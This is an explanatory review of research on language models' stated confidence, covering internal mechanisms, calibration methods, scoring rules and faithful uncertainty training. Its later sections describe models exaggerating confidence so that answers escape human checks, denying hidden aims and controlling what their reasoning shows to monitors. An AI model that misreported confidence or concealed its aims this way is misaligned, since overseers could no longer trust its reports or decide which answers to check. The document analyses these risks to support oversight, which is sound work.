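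Stated confidence may be consistent because it reflects something stable other than the model's chance of being right. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reports that models told to answer as an expert, a layman or a person of a particular race, gender or age changed their stated confidence in line with stereotypes, while their accuracy stayed the same. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) notes that there is no scientific consensus on what stated confidence represents or where it comes from. Researchers have since looked for that source inside models.

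### When a model forms its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* whether a model computes its confidence only on request or has already computed it when it finishes answering. They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with the answers it had written earlier, followed by a request for a confidence category. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break after the answer can't depend on the later request.

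The activations at the line break nevertheless affected the rating. Adding a pattern typical of high confidence there raised the stated confidence, and adding the opposite pattern lowered it. Making the same changes one token later had no effect. Replacing the line-break activations with those from a low-confidence question also lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

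Researchers blocked the position where the model writes its rating from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt, blocking that position from drawing on the line break after the answer changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to form a judgment right after answering and retrieve it later, but most ratings stayed the same even with the line break blocked, so information must also reach the rating by other routes.

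The stored judgment contains information beyond token confidence. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, whereas activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer evaluation of the answer's quality, but the additional information could be anything that influences the rating, including a tendency to express high confidence. Stated confidence was no better a guide to correctness than average token log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

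### The evidence behind a choice

A separate study looked at the probabilities of the answers themselves. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, showed four models images with two possible answers, such as which of two patches had more contrast. They measured how strongly each model favored its choice:

strength of preference = |ln [P(A) / P(B)]|

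If a model's stated confidence reflects the evidence behind its choice, as in signal detection theory, it should rise for right answers as the images get easier. It should fall for wrong answers, because the evidence behind a mistake on an easy image lies close to the decision criterion. If the model simply preferred its answer more strongly on easy images, its confidence would rise whether the answer was right or wrong.

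Kumaran and colleagues found the expected pattern in all but one of the combinations of model and visual task they analyzed. It also appeared when two of the models compared city populations, so it isn't limited to images. On harder questions about blurred scenes, the strength of preference still helped predict whether an answer was correct, but among wrong answers it did not decrease as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues leave open what the strength of preference represents in this task, because nobody knows how the evidence should behave there.

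They also told a model to withdraw its answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. The model withdrew 87.7% of its answers, and 99.95% of the rest were right. They call this near-optimal, which is true of how the model ranked its answers, but its threshold for keeping one was too high. Of the withdrawn answers, 91.2% were also right, so at least three quarters of them must have had a better than 60% chance, and the model should have kept those.

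### Signals that don't reach the stated number

Even when a model's activations contain information about its accuracy, its stated confidence may not reflect that information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* describes a probe, a weighted sum of activations, trained to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. On new questions, the probe explained 55% of the variance in accuracy. A second probe explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence, but its weights were almost at right angles to those of the first.

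Two probes can be at right angles and still measure the same thing, so right angles are limited evidence of separation. Suppose a model had only two activations, which always rose and fell together. A probe that used only the first would be at right angles to a probe that used only the second, yet both would give identical readings.

The study's correction method is better evidence that the model leaves information unused. It adjusts the activations until the stated confidence matches the accuracy probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. However, because the probe uses activations from before the model answers, it can estimate how often the model gets that question right, but not whether a particular answer is right. Finding the signal also required many graded answers.

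The study also reports a "reasoning contamination effect". When the prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, the directions for confidence and accuracy were partly opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. The instruction to solve the problem may have changed the activations. Reasoning itself can't be the cause, because the prompt asked for the rating first and the researchers recorded the activations before the model had written anything.

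### Confidence that ignores the answer

In the supplied-answer test, models gave right answers only slightly more confidence than plausible wrong ones. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, found a similar weakness with answers that models generated themselves. They sampled up to 30 answers per question from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared how probable each confidence rating was after different answers. For most pairs of answers, the probabilities were nearly the same.

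This result alone doesn't prove that the models ignore their answers. Some of the sampled answers may have meant the same thing, and a model that gives nearly everything the top rating would produce the same result. Seo and colleagues also traced how information flows through the models, and found that the confidence rating drew less on the answer than on the question.

They then trained models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same TriviaQA question, rewarding a large difference in confidence. The table compares the AUROC of this method with that of ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains on a version of the Brier score. The training did not include LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning.

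| Model | Test | Untrained | ADVICE | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LogiQA | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | LogiQA | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B | LogiQA | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Both methods improved discrimination, though less on LogiQA. ConfTuner did better for two of the three models without contrasting pairs of answers, so the results don't establish that ignoring the answer is the main cause of overconfidence. They show that training on a Brier-type score can raise AUROC, although it did not for Qwen3-8B in the experiment by Wang, Luo and colleagues.

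A model's stated confidence can also depend on which answer it is rating without depending on whether that answer is right. *Wired for Overconfidence* took questions that Qwen2.5-3B had answered wrongly with high confidence and replaced the model's answer before asking for a confidence rating. It measured how far the model's preference for high ratings over low ones fell, in logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities).

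| Replacement | Fall in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 8.50 |
| Right answer in another form | 8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | 7.71 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | 8.68 |

The model was less confident in any answer that wasn't its own. The experiment exaggerates this tendency because the researchers selected cases where the right answer lowered confidence. In other cases, the right answer raised confidence.

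For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, moderately weakening the internal components that contributed most to the high ratings reduced the ECE from 0.570 to 0.063, and weakening them slightly more reduced it to 0.020. But the Brier score, where lower is better, rose from 0.146 to 0.161 between those two settings. The answers were the same, so accuracy can't explain the rise. The stronger setting probably improved the level of confidence but reduced resolution.

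These studies are more compatible than they seem. Gemma's confidence collapsed when Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activations for its answer with averages, so the rating does depend on the answer. But it may depend largely on whether the answer resembles something the model would say, in which case a right answer and a typical mistake would get similar ratings. Most of the evidence comes from models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and frontier models may make better use of their answers when rating their confidence.

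### When honest reporting pays

Training can reward a model for its confidence statements, and the scoring rule determines which statement earns the most. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states c. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero only when c equals p. Stating the true probability is therefore optimal, which makes the rule proper.

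An apparently similar rule, the absolute gap between confidence and correctness, rewards exaggeration. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalties are:

| Stated confidence | Squared gap (Brier) | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Even a proper scoring rule can have bad effects if the model also chooses the answer. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. The reward that Wang, Luo and colleagues used avoids this by adding a point for a right answer. If p is the probability that the answer is right and c is the stated confidence, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability.

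Other rewards can undo the effect of a proper rule. Suppose people prefer confident replies, and training adds a bonus of b times the stated confidence. The model now does best by stating p + b/2. With b at 0.2, it adds ten percentage points to its confidence in every answer, up to 100%. All answers with at least a 90% chance of being correct then get the same rating of 100%, so the bonus causes saturation as well as overconfidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* cites earlier research in which training on human preferences inflated stated confidence.

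Penalizing low confidence has a similar effect. Suppose staff check every answer with a stated confidence below 80%, and the model loses 0.01 points in training for each check. Raising a 75% answer to 80% loses only 0.0025 points on average under the Brier score, so the model scores higher by exaggerating. The same is true of every answer between 70% and 80%, and these are answers that staff most need to see.

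A proper scoring rule also depends on the grader. If the grader marks correct answers as wrong when they are written in long sentences, the model scores best by stating the chance that the grader will accept its answer rather than the chance that it is correct.

### Misreporting in comparisons

Paired comparisons remove exaggeration that affects all answers equally, but not exaggeration that favors some of them. Suppose a model receives one point whenever the answer it reports higher confidence in is right. It scores best on average by choosing the answer that is more likely to be right. But if choosing answer A also avoids a check that deducts 0.2 points, it should choose A even when A is up to 20 percentage points less likely to be right than B.

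Consistency tests may not reveal a systematic error in a model's confidence. If a model compares 30 answers and always ranks the same wrong answer first, but ranks the rest correctly, its choices will contain no circular triads. They will also stay the same when someone repeats or reverses the pairs, and the choices in one half of the data will perfectly predict those in the other.

A simple rule such as "prefer answers about company policy" would produce matching choices in separate conversations without any memory of earlier ones. The number of matching choices needed for a false position in a ranking is therefore little protection, even though a false rating takes only one statement. The only way to detect the error is to grade some of the answers.

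### Training for faithful uncertainty

Some researchers train models to report their own uncertainty instead of their chance of being right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls a model's stated uncertainty faithful if it matches the model's internal state, whether or not the answer is correct. Researchers usually estimate that internal state from how often sampled answers agree, so if seven of ten agree, a faithful model should express about 70% confidence.

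Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, added suitable hedges to a model's sampled answers and trained the model on the results. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, rewarded models for following each sentence with a number that matched the agreement among samples. They also gave smaller rewards for right answers, factual calibration and the correct format.

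Their method also asks the model to predict how faithful its numbers are. The accuracy of that prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

If a response is more faithful than the average of the model's attempts, training multiplies its faithfulness advantage by 1 + Z. If the model predicts 0.9 and the actual value is 0.5, Z is 0.84, so the multiplier is 1.84 instead of the maximum of 2.

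The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen3 models on 2,000 PopQA questions, then tested them on ten datasets that included factual questions, mathematics and multiple-choice tests. The table gives averages for the two largest models. Faithfulness ranges from 0 to 1. The Brier score compares correctness with agreement among samples, not with stated confidence.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of agreement |
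|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With the multiplier | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Without the multiplier | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | With the multiplier | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The multiplier made a large difference for Qwen, whose faithfulness didn't improve without it. When another model turned the numbers into ordinary hedges, the two trained models still scored 0.82 and 0.83. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a prompt designed to improve faithfulness but not this training, scored 0.61 and 0.70.

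A faithful statement of confidence can still mislead. If a model repeats the same misconception in ten samples out of ten, a faithful report of its confidence is 100%, even though the answer is wrong. For Llama, the multiplier increased faithfulness but made agreement among samples a worse predictor of correctness. Liu and colleagues caution that faithfulness is no substitute for verification.

Later training can also stop a model's stated confidence from matching its internal confidence without visibly changing its wording. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, changes internal confidence but not necessarily how decisive the model sounds.

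### Reports about conduct and aims

In their survey, Liu and colleagues raise the possibility of asking models to report their beliefs, goals and thought processes. They also say the evidence is divided on whether models can monitor themselves. These self-reports differ from confidence about facts because researchers often can't mark them right or wrong, which AUROC, ECE, meta-d′ and proper scoring rules all require.

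Some questions about a model's conduct have checkable answers. If a coding model reports that it ran the tests before declaring a program finished, a log can confirm it. A question about what the model would do without supervision is harder to check, because any experiment has to create that situation convincingly. There may be no agreed way to establish the right answer to a question about the model's aims.

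Researchers can still measure how consistent such reports are, but high consistency can be falsely reassuring. A model that denies having hidden aims in all of 1,000 conversations is perfectly reliable, but it may either have no hidden aims or have them and have learned to deny them.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. When asked, it would deny having one 95% of the time if it had one and 99% of the time if it didn't. One denial lowers the chance of a hidden aim from 10% to only 9.6%, whereas an admission raises it to 36%. Asking again adds little if the model gives the same reply for the same reason. If training penalizes admissions until they are equally rare whether or not the model has a hidden aim, neither reply provides any information about whether it has one.

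Researchers can create some labels by training a model to have a known habit or aim, and then test whether the model's reports reveal it. Success would show that the reports can be accurate in that case, but not that they would be accurate about an aim nobody had planted. Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem either, because frontier models are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

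### One signal among several

The case for keeping self-reports is strongest for factual questions, where people can test them. Self-reports require almost no extra computation and contain information that other signals lack. In Gemma, average token probability explained only 8% of the variance in stated confidence, so each signal could correct some of the other's errors. If both signals followed bell curves of equal width, combining them would raise the AUROC modestly, from 0.75 for token probability alone to about 0.78, without additional samples.

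Several signals of a model's confidence can be wrong together, which is a reason not to rely on them. A common misconception can give a false answer a high confidence rating, a high token probability and complete agreement among samples. Rewards can also distort a confidence report more as the report becomes more important, because exaggeration can earn more reward when the report decides whether someone checks the answer.

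The two cases support treating low confidence or an admission of misconduct as a good reason to look more closely, without exempting high-confidence answers or denials from random checks. Thresholds and budgets can still determine where most checks are made, provided that training doesn't penalize the model for reports that lead to a check. Random checks of conduct need to use logs, tests and other evidence that doesn't come from the model's own account.
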